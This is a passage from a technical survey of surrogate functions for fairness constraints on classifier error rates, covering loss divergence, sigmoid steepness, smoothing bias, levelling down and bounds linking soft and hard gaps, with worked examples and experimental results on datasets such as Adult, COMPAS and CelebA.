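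Their other criticism is that a flexible model can satisfy the constraint by changing the logits of a few people. In the running example, lowering the logit of one accepted member of group A from 2.94 to 0.87 removes the whole linear gap. That person is still accepted, so the hard gap remains −0.5. A simple model is less able to do this, because changing one person's logit also changes the logits of many others.

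To test this, they trained classifiers on 1,000 records from Adult, a census dataset for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The classifiers used an RBF kernel, which compares each person with a set of reference people and allows curved decision boundaries. When regularisation was weak and the model could become complex, tightening the linear constraint had no visible effect on the difference in acceptance rates. With stronger regularisation, tightening the constraint reduced the difference. The linear surrogate also worked reasonably well for linear classifiers on some datasets, so the criticism applies mainly to flexible models.

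The clearest evidence on error rates comes from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with written attributes such as "black hair". The classifiers used 38 of these attributes to predict whether a person was smiling, and the groups were men and women. The constraint applied to TPR, and the table gives averages over ten repetitions.

| Classifier | Hard TPR gap | Linear gap | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
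| Linear, no constraint | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| Linear, covariance constraint | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| RBF, no constraint | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| RBF, covariance constraint | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Linear, SearchFair | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

In the linear classifier, the constraint removed more than 90% of the linear gap but only about 15% of the hard gap. In the RBF classifier, the hard gap did not change. SearchFair, the method proposed in the paper, chooses the penalty weight by checking the hard gap. It nearly eliminated the hard gap but left a linear gap of 0.38, which a strict covariance constraint would not have allowed.

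### Upper and lower hinge bounds

Zhang and colleagues avoid subtracting one group's surrogate from the other's by rewriting the gap as a sum. In terms of TPR,

TPR_A − TPR_B = (share of A accepted) + (share of B rejected) − 1.

Replacing each share with an average of max(0, 1 + z) or max(0, 1 − z) gives a convex upper bound on the gap, and using averages of min(1, z) and min(1, −z) instead gives a concave lower bound. Training then has to keep the upper bound below one tolerance and the lower bound above another.

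The bounds are very loose. In the running example they place the hard gap between −1.45 and 1.57, although any difference between two rates must lie between −1 and 1. For a single person, the upper function exceeds the lower one by max(1, |z|), which is at least 1. The distance between the bounds is the sum of the two groups' averages of this quantity, so it is always at least 2. No classifier can therefore keep both bounds within 0.1 of zero, whatever the data.

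Zhang and colleagues convert the desired gap into a tolerance with a formula that depends on the surrogate. Lohaus and colleagues found that the method still failed on their synthetic data. With equal tolerances in the two directions, the problem had no solution for any tolerance up to 1.13. With a tolerance of 0 in one direction, it had no solution for any tolerance up to 1.95 in the other. A hard gap cannot exceed 1, so a tolerance above 1 does not restrict it.

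Bendekgey and Sudderth keep the sum but impose only the bound in the direction of the existing disparity. Their "log-sigmoid sum" replaces the hinge with a rescaled log-sigmoid. Using one bound removes the contradiction. The soft gap cannot become a large negative number because both terms of the sum are positive. With the sigmoid, the sum and the difference give the same constraint, since σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z).

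### When the loss falls without limit

An unbounded surrogate can also make training break down. Bendekgey and Sudderth minimise

average cross-entropy + λ × (soft gap, A − B),

where A is the group that the unconstrained classifier favours. They use the signed gap because only one direction of the constraint is active at the start, and because a surrogate such as the linear one may have to fall well below 0 before the hard gap becomes small. The risk is that a negative soft gap lowers the total, so training may be able to reduce the loss for ever by making it more negative.

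Bendekgey and Sudderth's *Supplement* proves when this happens by following a single weight. Suppose a feature is never negative, such as an indicator equal to 1 for people in a certain occupation, and is more common in group A. For demographic parity, the proof has four steps.

1. Lower the feature's weight towards −∞. Everyone who has the feature gets a logit that falls towards −∞, and nobody else's logit changes.
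2. Cross-entropy rises for the people with the feature whose label is 1. Their loss, −log σ(z), is close to −z when z is very negative, so it grows at a constant rate. Per unit of weight, the average loss rises by at most r, the share of all people who have both the feature and label 1. For people with label 0 the loss falls towards 0.
3. The soft gap falls, because more of group A has the feature. If the surrogate's slope far to the left is δ, the gap eventually falls by δ × (f_A − f_B) per unit of weight, where f_A and f_B are the shares of the two groups with the feature.
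4. The fairness gain outpaces the loss of accuracy when λδ(f_A − f_B) is greater than r. The critical multiplier is therefore λ* = r / (δ × (f_A − f_B)).

When λ is above λ*, each further reduction of the weight lowers the total loss by a roughly constant amount, so the loss has no minimum. Suppose 3% of group A and 1% of group B work in the occupation, and 0.5% of all people work in it and have label 1. With the linear surrogate, δ is 1 and λ* is 0.005/0.02 = 0.25. At λ = 0.3, each reduction of the weight by 1 adds about 0.005 to cross-entropy and subtracts 0.006 from the fairness term.

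If the feature is more common in group B, the same argument applies with the weight going to +∞, the slope far to the right, and the people with label 0 incurring the loss. For features with values other than 0 and 1, averages replace the shares. A model's overall threshold is the lowest λ* among its features.

On the Adult dataset, the indicator for working in protective services, such as the police, sets a threshold of about 0.066 for the linear surrogate under demographic parity. Above that value, the average log-likelihood (cross-entropy with the sign reversed) became far worse. Accuracy hardly showed the problem because only 4% of people had this feature. A developer who monitored only accuracy and acceptance rates could have missed it.

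The theorem for equality of opportunity has the same form, but f_A and f_B are the shares among people with one true label. This makes the problem worse for FPR, because a feature that occurs only among group A's unqualified members has r = 0, so λ* is 0. Sending its weight to −∞ improves the predictions and lowers the soft gap without limit. Census columns are fixed in advance, but a neural network learns features during training, and gradient descent may find one that comes close to this.

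Surrogates that are flat on the left work better here. For FPR, both the one-sided linear surrogate and the log-sigmoid have a threshold of at least p_B0, the share of the whole dataset that is in group B and has label 0. With the log-sigmoid, this is because −log σ(−z) is exactly the cross-entropy of a person with label 0. Adding the penalty therefore changes the weight of people with label 0 in the ordinary loss to 1 + λ/p_A0 in group A and 1 − λ/p_B0 in group B. If λ is below p_B0, all the weights are positive, so the loss cannot fall below zero. For TPR, the surrogate has to be the mirror image, log σ(z), which is flat on the right, because the FPR version would not give this guarantee.

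The sigmoid is flat at both ends, so pushing an extreme logit further out barely lowers the soft gap. The soft gap is at least −1 and cross-entropy is at least 0, so the total loss cannot fall below −λ, and λ* is therefore infinite.

An absolute or squared penalty, like those in the previous section, also avoids this failure with any surrogate because it is never negative, but it does not make a linear soft gap a better measure of the hard gap. L2 regularisation, which penalises large weights, also keeps the weights from diverging, though Bendekgey and Sudderth point out that they may still grow large enough to damage the predictions.

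A single outlier at a finite distance can cause similar damage. In a synthetic two-feature dataset, an unconstrained logistic regression had an accuracy of 0.89 and a gap in acceptance rates of 0.33. Both the linear surrogate and the log-sigmoid sum reduced the gap to 0.03, with an accuracy of 0.74. Bendekgey and Sudderth then added one person from group B at (1000, 1000), far beyond everyone else, whom the classifier already labelled correctly. The log-sigmoid boundary did not move, but accuracy with the linear surrogate fell to 0.53 at the same gap. A small change in the model's weights could greatly change the outlier's logit, and therefore group B's average.

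### Experiments on tables, images and text

Bendekgey and Sudderth compared the surrogates on five datasets.

| Dataset | Prediction | Groups | Model | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Income above $50,000 | Sex | Logistic regression | 30,162 people |
| COMPAS | Reoffending within two years | Race | Logistic regression | 5,273 defendants |
| CelebA | Smiling | Sex | Image network | 162,770 training photographs |
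| Faces of the World | Smiling | Gender | Image network, first trained on CelebA | 6,171 training photographs |
| Yelp | Review of four or five stars | Gender, inferred from first name | BERT, a pre-trained language model | 337,723 reviews |

They trained each model repeatedly with increasing λ and plotted the hard gap against accuracy and log-likelihood. They tested demographic parity on all five datasets and equality of opportunity on three, using false negatives for Adult and CelebA and false positives for COMPAS.

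In the demographic-parity runs on CelebA, the linear surrogate collapsed almost immediately, with an average log-likelihood about 1,000 times worse than its competitors'. The theory predicts this collapse for a network that is free to learn its own features. The collapse was milder on Faces of the World and Yelp. Bendekgey and Sudderth suspect that pre-training helped, because those networks started with features already useful for prediction.

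The one-sided linear surrogate broke down on COMPAS, where it passed its critical value. The log-sigmoid difference has the same slopes at both ends and could in principle fail in the same way, but it did not in any of the experiments. Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute this to its smoothness. In additional tests on Adult and COMPAS, they found that training took about ten times as many iterations with kinked surrogates as with log-sigmoids.

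*Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) tests an optimisation algorithm on COMPAS after replacing the sigmoid in its fairness constraints with log(1 + e^z)/log 4 or with max(0, 0.5 + z). Both functions are convex and, like the sigmoid, equal 0.5 at the threshold. The error shrank by a roughly constant factor at each stage with the smooth function but not with the kinked one. Convex surrogates evidently still appeal to people who need optimisation guarantees, even though these two grow without bound as z increases.

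The log-sigmoid sum never degenerated, but it had a worse log-likelihood than the log-sigmoid difference. Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute this to the sum's penalty on confident predictions. The sigmoid was also stable, but its accuracy was slightly lower on the large datasets. They conjecture that it creates additional local optima where training can get stuck, because it is not convex and is nearly flat for extreme logits.

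They did not test that conjecture separately. Each network experiment used a single train-test split, so a slight difference in accuracy is weak evidence against the sigmoid. The collapse of the linear surrogate is far too large to be caused by the split.

### People far from the boundary

Real datasets contain some people with extreme logits. Yao and colleagues trained logistic regressions on Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing and drew box plots of each person's signed distance from the boundary. The outliers made up 7.61% of Adult, 5.12% of COMPAS and 0.82% of Bank Marketing, and nearly all of them had positive predictions. A box plot defines an outlier relative to the spread of the other points, so the distance that counts as extreme can differ between datasets.

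These people can dominate a group's average with a linear surrogate, whereas with a sigmoid, someone with a logit of 20 counts practically the same as someone with a logit of 5. Yao and colleagues compared the surrogates under demographic parity, using a linear classifier throughout. The table shows accuracy, then the absolute gap in acceptance rates on test data and the gap's standard deviation. The last row uses σ(wz), a sigmoid whose steepness w they chose from five values on validation data.

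| Surrogate | Adult | Bank Marketing | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.838; 0.182 ± 0.018 | 0.910; 0.192 ± 0.003 | 0.666; 0.281 ± 0.035 |
| Linear | 0.810; 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.892; 0.037 ± 0.041 | 0.636; 0.039 ± 0.022 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.808; 0.052 ± 0.025 | 0.894; 0.043 ± 0.038 | 0.629; 0.039 ± 0.021 |
| Hinge | 0.808; 0.051 ± 0.025 | 0.891; 0.035 ± 0.037 | 0.625; 0.033 ± 0.021 |
| Sigmoid | 0.802; 0.033 ± 0.011 | 0.889; 0.021 ± 0.044 | 0.629; 0.034 ± 0.013 |
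| σ(wz) | 0.805; 0.029 ± 0.010 | 0.889; 0.014 ± 0.031 | 0.627; 0.030 ± 0.018 |

Every surrogate removed at least two-thirds of the original gap. The linear surrogate's result is consistent with Lohaus and colleagues' finding that it can work for simple models. On Adult, the sigmoid left a little over half the gap that the linear surrogate did, but its accuracy was 0.8 percentage points lower. On the other two datasets, the differences between surrogates were smaller than the standard deviations. The classifiers also differ in accuracy, so a smaller gap may be partly due to a stronger effective penalty.

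The results also do not closely track the share of outliers. If extreme logits were the main problem, the sigmoid should have helped least on Bank Marketing, where they were rarest. Yet its average gap there was 43% smaller than the linear surrogate's, compared with 13% smaller on COMPAS. The standard deviations are too large for this comparison to settle the question.

For equalised odds, the outliers would probably affect TPR more than one would expect from these overall percentages, because most of them have positive predictions and a reasonably accurate classifier gives more of those to people with label 1. In the FPR cells, any outlier with a positive prediction is a confident mistake. There may be few such mistakes, but an unbounded surrogate weights each one in proportion to how wrong the classifier is.

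## How steepness changes the sigmoid's value and its gradient

The plain sigmoid misses the hard gap in the running example entirely, but a steeper one comes much closer. Multiplying the logit by a steepness w gives the surrogate σ(wz), which approaches the step function as w grows. Many papers write it as σ(z/T), where T = 1/w is the temperature. (Others use "temperature" for w itself. *Private Rate-Constrained Optimization with Applications to Fair Learning* (2025), which extends soft rates to more than two classes, is one of them.)

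| Steepness w | Soft TPR, group A | Soft TPR, group B | Soft gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.692 | −0.14 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.884 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.983 | −0.48 |
| Actual decisions | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.50 |

At w = 10 the soft gap is close to the hard gap, but a steeper sigmoid is flat at more people's scores. Buyl and colleagues describe choosing the steepness as a trade-off between the hardness of the decision and the quality of its gradient.

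The effect of w depends on the size of the logits, because only the product wz enters the formula. Doubling w changes the soft rate exactly as doubling every logit would. If a network's logits grow during training, the sigmoid becomes steeper in effect even though w is fixed, and shrinking the logits can cancel the effect of a large w.

Some methods apply the steep sigmoid to the predicted probability p instead of the logit z. Near the threshold, p − 0.5 is approximately z/4, so a steepness of 20 on probabilities corresponds to about 5 on logits. The slope with respect to the logit includes an extra factor of p(1 − p), which shrinks away from the threshold and weakens the gradient for confident predictions. *Fairness Risks for Group-conditionally Missing Demographics* (2024) converts probabilities back to logits before applying the temperature to improve numerical performance.

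### Smoothing as added noise

Let ε be a random number from the logistic distribution with scale T, a bell-shaped distribution centred on 0. The probability that ε is below u is σ(u/T). Because the distribution is symmetric,

P(z + ε > 0) = σ(z/T) = σ(wz).

A cell's soft rate is therefore what its hard rate would be, on average, if independent noise were added to every logit before each decision. At w = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.81 and gives each person the same chance of acceptance as the random draws described earlier.

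The difference between the soft and hard rates is the smoothing bias. Let F(t) be the share of a cell with a logit of t or less, and let f be the density of the logits. The hard rate is 1 − F(0) and the soft rate is the average of 1 − F(−ε). For small noise,

F(−ε) ≈ F(0) − ε·f(0) + ½ε²·f′(0).

The average of ε is 0 and the average of ε² is π²T²/3, which gives

soft rate − hard rate ≈ −(π²/6) × T² × f′(0).

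If more people score just above the threshold than just below it, f′(0) is positive. The noise then moves more scores down across the threshold than up, so the soft rate is too low. This is usually the case for people with label 1 when the classifier is reasonably accurate. For people with label 0, the density usually slopes the other way, so the soft FPR is too high.

Subtracting the two groups gives the surrogate-fairness gap:

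hard gap − soft gap ≈ (π²/6) × T² × (f_A′(0) − f_B′(0)).

The biases cancel if the two densities have the same slope at the threshold. Otherwise, doubling the steepness w cuts the error to about a quarter if T is already small compared with the spread of the logits.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a paper on fairness across many small intersecting groups, proves a bound that does not require a smooth density. It applies the sigmoid to probabilities, with temperature τ, and assumes that each group's density is at most L within a distance δ of the threshold. The soft and hard gaps then differ by at most

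4Lτ log 2 + 2e^(−δ/τ).

The first term comes from the area between the sigmoid and the step function, which is 2τ log 2. Multiplying by the density and counting both groups gives 4Lτ log 2. The second term covers people further than δ from the threshold. The bound shrinks in proportion to τ rather than τ² because it allows for the worst case, in which everyone near the threshold is on the same side, so the errors cannot cancel.

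### Kernel estimates of a rate

This kind of smoothing is called kernel estimation in statistics. A kernel density estimate replaces each data point with a small bump of area 1/N, whose width is called the bandwidth, and adds up the bumps. If the bumps are logistic with scale T, a person's bump, centred at z, has area σ(z/T)/N above 0, so the total area above 0 is the soft rate.

*A Fair Classifier Using Kernel Density Estimation* (Cho, Hwang and Suh, 2020) builds an equalised-odds penalty this way. It places a Gaussian kernel on each predicted probability p, so each person counts as Φ((p − 0.5)/h), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function and h is the bandwidth. The paper's bandwidth of 0.1 corresponds to a steepness of about 4 on logits and gives a soft gap of −0.34 in the running example.

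The penalty compares each group's rate with the rate for everyone who has the same label. It replaces the absolute value of the gap with the Huber function, which is quadratic for small gaps and linear for large ones. In the synthetic experiment the switch comes at a gap of 1, and two rates can't differ by more than that, so the penalty is effectively quadratic.

Cho and colleagues argue that a rough choice of bandwidth is enough to estimate a rate. They drew 10,000 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, then estimated the share above 0.5, whose true value is 0.5. Bandwidths of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave estimates of 0.506, 0.508 and 0.509.

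This test is very easy because the threshold is at the peak of the distribution, where f′ is 0 and the smoothing bias vanishes. The distribution is also far wider than any set of probabilities could be. With a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the true share above 0.5 would be 0.841, and smoothing with a bandwidth of 0.1 would give about 0.814. This error is modest but matters if the developer wants gaps of 0.01 or 0.02.

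### Two groups with different spreads

A case with normally distributed logits shows how large the bias can be. The plain sigmoid σ(z) is within 0.01 of Φ(z/1.7) everywhere, so Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1.7/w is a good substitute for the logistic noise. If the logits of a group's qualified members have mean m and standard deviation s, then

hard TPR = Φ(m/s) and soft TPR ≈ Φ(m/√(s² + (1.7/w)²)).

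Suppose group A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and group B has a standard deviation of 3, perhaps because the features are more informative about its members. In the table, group B's mean is the value that makes the soft gap 0.

| Steepness w | Mean logit, group B | Hard TPR, group A | Hard TPR, group B | Hard gap (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 0.841 | 0.720 | 0.121 |
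| 2 | 2.38 | 0.841 | 0.786 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 0.841 | 0.830 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 2.96 | 0.841 | 0.838 | 0.003 |

At w = 1 both soft TPRs are 0.694. The noise lowers group A's rate by 0.147 but group B's by 0.026, because the same noise has less effect when the logits are widely spread. By w = 10 the noise is small compared with both spreads, and the hard gap is only 0.003.

If the two standard deviations are equal, then at any steepness the soft gap is 0 exactly when the means are equal, and the hard gap is then also 0. A plain sigmoid may therefore work well when the two groups' logit distributions have similar shapes. This may help explain why the tuned σ(wz) that Yao and colleagues tested on linear classifiers did only slightly better than the plain sigmoid.

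### Who receives the gradient

By the chain rule, the slope of σ(wz) with respect to a person's logit is

wσ(wz)(1 − σ(wz)).

The area under this slope, as a function of z, is 1 for every w. A larger w makes it taller and narrower. Its peak, at the threshold, is w/4, and 90% of the area lies where |z| is below 2.94/w. At w = 1 this band contains 97% of group A's qualified members in the Gaussian example, but at w = 10 it contains only 14%. (The resulting noise in small samples is the subject of a later section.)

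These are the slopes for the eight people in the running example:

| Qualified people | Logit | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 5 | w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, accepted | 2.94 | 0.048 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Group A, rejected | −1.10 | 0.188 | 0.180 | 0.020 | 0.0002 |
| Group B, accepted | 0.41 | 0.240 | 0.426 | 0.514 | 0.168 |

For a given logit z, the slope is greatest when w is about 1.54/|z| and falls as w increases further. It peaks at w = 1.4 for the rejected members of group A and at w = 3.8 for those in group B. Once w|z| is well above 1.54, the slope shrinks roughly as w·e^(−w|z|). The people whose decisions are furthest from changing therefore contribute almost nothing to training, which is known as the vanishing-gradient problem.

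*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* treats the concentration of gradients near the threshold as an advantage, because decisions can flip there. This works well if both groups have people near the threshold. If one group has many more than the other, its soft rate moves more, whether or not it is the disadvantaged group. This happens because a group's average sigmoid slope is a kernel estimate of its density at the threshold, so the density determines how far its soft rate moves when all its logits shift by the same small amount.

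### Levelling down

At w = 10, gradient descent can shrink the penalty in the running example by raising the scores of group A's rejected members or by lowering the scores of group B's members. The sigmoid's slope is about 1,000 times as large for each member of group B as for each rejected member of group A, so gradient descent closes the gap almost entirely by lowering group B's scores.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) uses the term "levelling down" for reducing a disparity by making the better-off group worse off. Lowering group B's TPR does not help the qualified people whom the classifier rejects in group A. In lending, it means refusing loans to people in group B who would have repaid them, in order to equalise the two groups' TPRs.

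Training can get stuck when all eight logits are shifted by the same amount b, with w = 10 and an absolute penalty. If b starts above 0.38, gradient descent raises it until the classifier accepts everybody. If b starts between −0.41 and 0.38, including at 0, gradient descent lowers it until group B's logits reach 0. Group B's soft TPR is then 0.5, the same as group A's, and training stops at this local optimum.

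At this point, all four members of group B have the same logit, so their hard TPR is 1 if that logit is slightly above 0 (a hard gap of −0.5) and 0 if it is slightly below (a hard gap of 0.5). Either way, the hard gap differs from the soft gap, which is 0, even though the sigmoid is steep. The smoothing-bias formula does not cover this case because it assumes that the density changes little within the sigmoid's narrow band, and training has just moved half of the people into that band. If group B's logits varied more widely, about half of its members would fall on each side of 0. The hard gap would then close, but only because the classifier would reject half of the qualified people in group B as well.

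These changes raise the prediction loss, though not always by much. Once a classifier has minimised cross-entropy, small changes to its scores barely raise the loss, and larger changes raise it more. Suppose the predictions are calibrated, so that the two rejected people in group A share their score of 0.25 with six unqualified people. Raising all eight to the threshold adds about 1.05 to the total cross-entropy. The four qualified people in group B share their score of 0.60 with two or three unqualified people, and lowering all of them to the threshold adds only about 0.13.

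Better optimisation would therefore not remove all levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* makes the same point about the exact problem, where equalising TPRs at the smallest loss of accuracy involves both raising the worse-off group's rate and lowering the better-off group's. A steep sigmoid adds a bias towards whichever group is closer to the threshold. A developer can detect both effects by comparing each group's TPR before and after training, since the gap alone does not show which rate moved.

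### Tests of different steepness values

Jin, Li and Feng (2024) compared different steepnesses in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*. Their penalty reduces the gap between two groups' acceptance rates at the threshold where that gap is largest. They trained small neural networks on Adult and Bank Marketing with a steepness of 5, 10, 20 or 50, applied to predicted probabilities. Steepnesses of 10 and 20, which correspond to about 2.5 and 5 on logits, gave the best trade-offs between accuracy and fairness.

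Jin and colleagues attribute the poor results at a scaling of 50 to vanishing gradients and those at 5 to a loose approximation. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment measured only the final trade-off, not the gradients. It also used demographic parity and a moving threshold, so the best values for equalised odds at a fixed threshold may differ. In *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025) used a different optimiser and had no added difficulty at a scaling of 50, so the training algorithm probably matters too.

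*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compares a steep sigmoid with raw probabilities on equality of opportunity, which is closer to the present problem. The experiment divided Adult into 228 intersecting groups, which averaged about five people with label 1 each in the training data. It measured the excess, meaning the part of each group's hard TPR gap that sampling noise could not explain. When the excess averaged about 0.001, replacing the steep sigmoid with raw probabilities raised test cross-entropy by about 0.14. Raw probabilities also did worse on COMPAS across the middle of the range. The benefit of matching the hard decisions evidently outweighed the loss of gradient in these experiments.

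Another ablation in the same paper addresses a gradient that vanishes for whole groups. The method multiplies each group's fairness gradient by a factor that shrinks towards 0 when the group's gap is small enough to be noise. A small additional penalty without this factor preserves some of the gradient. Adding the penalty reduced the average excess on COMPAS to about 0.018, from about 0.06 regardless of the fairness term's weight. A developer could apply the same idea to individuals by adding a lightly weighted soft gap with w = 1 to a steep one. The shallow term would provide a usable gradient for people far from the threshold, but it would also bring back some of the plain sigmoid's bias.

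### Raising the steepness gradually

Another remedy is to start with a small w and increase it during training. In the running example, w = 1 gives no penalty gradient because the soft gap is 0. At w = 2 the gap is −0.14, and the slope is 0.18 for the rejected members of group A and 0.43 for group B. Group B still moves more, but by a factor of about 2.4 instead of 1,000. If the early stages bring the rejected people close enough to the threshold, their slope is still usable when w becomes large.

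*Private Synthetic Data for Multitask Learning and Marginal Queries* (2022) tests such a schedule on the related problem of creating artificial records whose counts match target counts. Some of these counts depend on whether a value crosses a threshold. The method replaces the thresholds with sigmoids and doubles their steepness each round. Its average and largest errors were both lower than with any fixed steepness tested.

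That method is only partly comparable to fairness training, because it can adjust each artificial record directly and only has to match the counts, whereas a classifier has shared parameters and a prediction loss. Raising w also changes the penalty, so a multiplier that suits the early stages may be too weak or too strong later.

### Piecewise-linear surrogates

Mondal, Ansari and Das (2025), in *APFEx*, a method for fairness across intersecting groups, criticise the tanh surrogate because its gradient vanishes away from the threshold and because its steepness near the threshold can make updates unstable when many people have scores there. The version they discuss, ½tanh(5(p − 0.5)) + ½, is identical to σ(10(p − 0.5)), so both criticisms apply equally to a steep sigmoid.

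Their alternative is a straight ramp. For a threshold of 0 and a half-width γ, the ramp equals 0 when z is below −γ, (z + γ)/(2γ) when z is between −γ and γ, and 1 when z is above γ. Its slope is 1/(2γ) between −γ and γ and 0 outside that range.

In the running example, a ramp with γ = 1.2 gives a soft gap of −0.15, about the same as a sigmoid with w = 2. The ramp's slope is 0.42 for both the rejected members of group A and the members of group B, so the penalty raises the rejected members of A as strongly as it lowers the members of B. But with γ = 1.0, the rejected members of A fall outside the band and their slope is 0. The ramp therefore spreads the gradient more evenly than a sigmoid within the band but gives none outside it, where a sigmoid would still give a little.

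The experiments in *APFEx* do not test this use of the ramp. Mondal and colleagues apply it to uncertain group membership and leave the predictions in softmax or tanh form. When each person's group is known, the membership weights are 0 or 1.

Many of the reported gaps of exactly 0 also seem to result from giving everyone the same decision. On COMPAS, two versions of the method have an accuracy of 0.4578 and a third has 0.5422, all with a standard deviation of 0.0130. These two accuracies add up to 1, as they would if the first two versions accepted everyone and the third rejected everyone, or the reverse. The heart-disease results show the same pattern, with accuracies of 0.4243 and 0.5757. On CelebA the classifier remained useful, with an accuracy of about 0.85 and a TPR gap of about 0.01, but that result cannot be attributed to the ramp.

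### Straight-through gradients

A straight-through gradient uses different functions for the value of the penalty and for its slope. The program computes the gap from actual decisions, then uses the sigmoid's slope in place of the step function's when it computes the gradient. For a squared TPR penalty, the update for a qualified member of group A uses

2 × hard gap × (1/N_A1) × wσ(wz)(1 − σ(wz)),

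where N_A1 is the number of people in group A with label 1. The update for group B has the opposite sign and uses its own cell size.

In the running example, this produces a useful gradient even at w = 1 because it uses the hard gap instead of the soft one. The gradient raises the scores of the rejected members of group A and lowers the scores of the members of group B, with slopes of 0.19 and 0.24. It becomes zero once the hard gap is 0, so differences in confidence that leave the decisions equal are not penalised.

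However, the update is no longer the gradient of the penalty, so the usual convergence guarantees for gradient descent do not apply. The hard gap also jumps when someone's score crosses the threshold, which can abruptly reverse the direction of the updates. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* uses a similar programming technique to hold its noise threshold constant while computing gradients, but its gaps are still soft, so its results are not evidence for or against straight-through training.

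## When a small soft gap guarantees a small hard gap

A steeper sigmoid brings the soft gap closer to the hard gap, but a small soft gap guarantees a small hard gap only if people's scores meet certain conditions. To see which conditions matter, define each person's substitution error as

e_i = 1{z_i > 0} − φ(z_i),

the actual decision minus the number that stands in for it. The mean error in a cell is its hard rate minus its soft rate. Subtracting group B's mean from group A's gives

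hard gap − soft gap = (mean error in group A) − (mean error in group B).

Yao and colleagues state this identity for demographic parity, and it holds unchanged among people with the same true label.

With the plain sigmoid, an accepted person has an error of 1 − p and a rejected person has an error of −p. In the running example, the errors in group A are 0.05, 0.05, −0.25 and −0.25, with a mean of −0.10. Everyone in group B has an error of 0.40. The difference between the group means is −0.50, which is the entire hard gap.

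The soft gap is close to the hard gap if the errors are small in both groups, or if they are large but cancel because they have the same mean in both. Large errors cancelled in the earlier Gaussian example when the two groups had equal spreads. A developer can't rely on cancellation without knowing the shape of both distributions, so most guarantees require small errors.

### Groups on either side of the threshold

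No continuous surrogate can guarantee a small hard gap for every set of scores. Suppose every qualified member of group A has a logit of h and every qualified member of group B has a logit of −h, where h > 0. The hard gap is 1 however small h is, but the soft gap is φ(h) − φ(−h), which tends to 0 as h shrinks because φ is continuous.

With the plain sigmoid and h = 0.01, the soft gap is 0.005. Raising the steepness to 50 increases it to 0.245, but then reducing h to 0.0001 lowers it to 0.0025. For any fixed steepness, scores close enough to the threshold can hide the whole disparity.

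*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proves a similar result for raw probabilities when the scores have a continuous distribution. The soft and hard gaps can differ by almost 1, and no single constant multiplier converts the soft gap into the hard gap. Two groups with probabilities just either side of the threshold would need a very large multiplier, while the earlier groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6 would need a multiplier of 0 because their hard gap is 0.

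Training can produce scores close to the threshold, as it did for group B in the earlier levelling-down example.

### The bound from doubling the sigmoid

Bendekgey and Sudderth attribute a fairness guarantee to the sigmoid because 2σ(z) is never below the step function. Whenever z is above 0, σ(z) is above 0.5, so doubling it gives more than 1. Applying this to the people accepted in group A and its mirror image to the people rejected in group B gives

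hard gap = (share of A accepted) + (share of B rejected) − 1
≤ 2 × soft TPR_A + 2 × (1 − soft TPR_B) − 1
= 2 × soft gap + 1.

When the soft gap is 0, this bound guarantees only that the hard gap is at most 1, which is true of every classifier. The groups on either side of the threshold come arbitrarily close to this limit, so the bound can't be improved without further assumptions. The same bound holds for σ(wz) at any steepness.

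The bound becomes informative when the soft gap is negative. To guarantee a hard gap of at most 0.1, training would have to bring the soft gap down to −0.45, meaning that the mean predicted probability was 45 percentage points lower in group A than in group B. A perfect classifier with complete confidence would fail this requirement because its soft gap is 0. Meeting the requirement would not rule out a disparity in the other direction. If group A's probabilities were all just below 0.5 and group B's were all 0.95, the soft gap would be about −0.45 and the hard gap would be −1.

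Bendekgey and Sudderth formally claim that some limit on the soft gap achieves the desired hard gap. In practice, they suggest raising λ and monitoring the hard gap until it is small enough, which does not require knowing that limit.

### A bound for scores away from the threshold

A small soft gap guarantees a small hard gap if everyone's surrogate value is close to their actual decision. Suppose φ(z) is at least 1 − γ for every accepted person and at most γ for every rejected person, where γ is below 0.5. Let h_A and h_B be the two groups' hard rates. The proof has three steps.

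1. A group with hard rate h has its lowest possible soft rate when accepted people have a value of 1 − γ and rejected people have 0. This rate is (1 − γ)h. The highest possible soft rate, with values of 1 and γ, is (1 − γ)h + γ.
2. The soft gap is therefore at least (1 − γ)(h_A − h_B) − γ and at most (1 − γ)(h_A − h_B) + γ.
3. Rearranging both inequalities gives

|hard gap| ≤ (|soft gap| + γ)/(1 − γ).

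When the soft gap is 0, the hard gap is at most γ/(1 − γ), and it can reach that value. Suppose each group has nine qualified people. In group A, all nine have a surrogate value of 0.9. In group B, eight have a value of practically 1 and one has 0.1. Both soft TPRs are 0.9, but the classifier rejects one person in group B, so the hard gap is 1/9, which equals the bound for γ = 0.1.

In the running example, γ depends on group B, whose members are closest to the threshold:

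| Steepness w | Soft gap (A − B) | γ | Upper bound on the absolute hard gap | Actual absolute hard gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.400 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −0.14 | 0.308 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.38 | 0.116 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 10 | −0.48 | 0.017 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

To guarantee a hard gap of at most ε, the bound requires an absolute soft gap of no more than ε(1 − γ) − γ. For ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, the limit is about 0.04. If γ is above about 0.048, even a soft gap of 0 does not guarantee a hard gap of at most 0.05.

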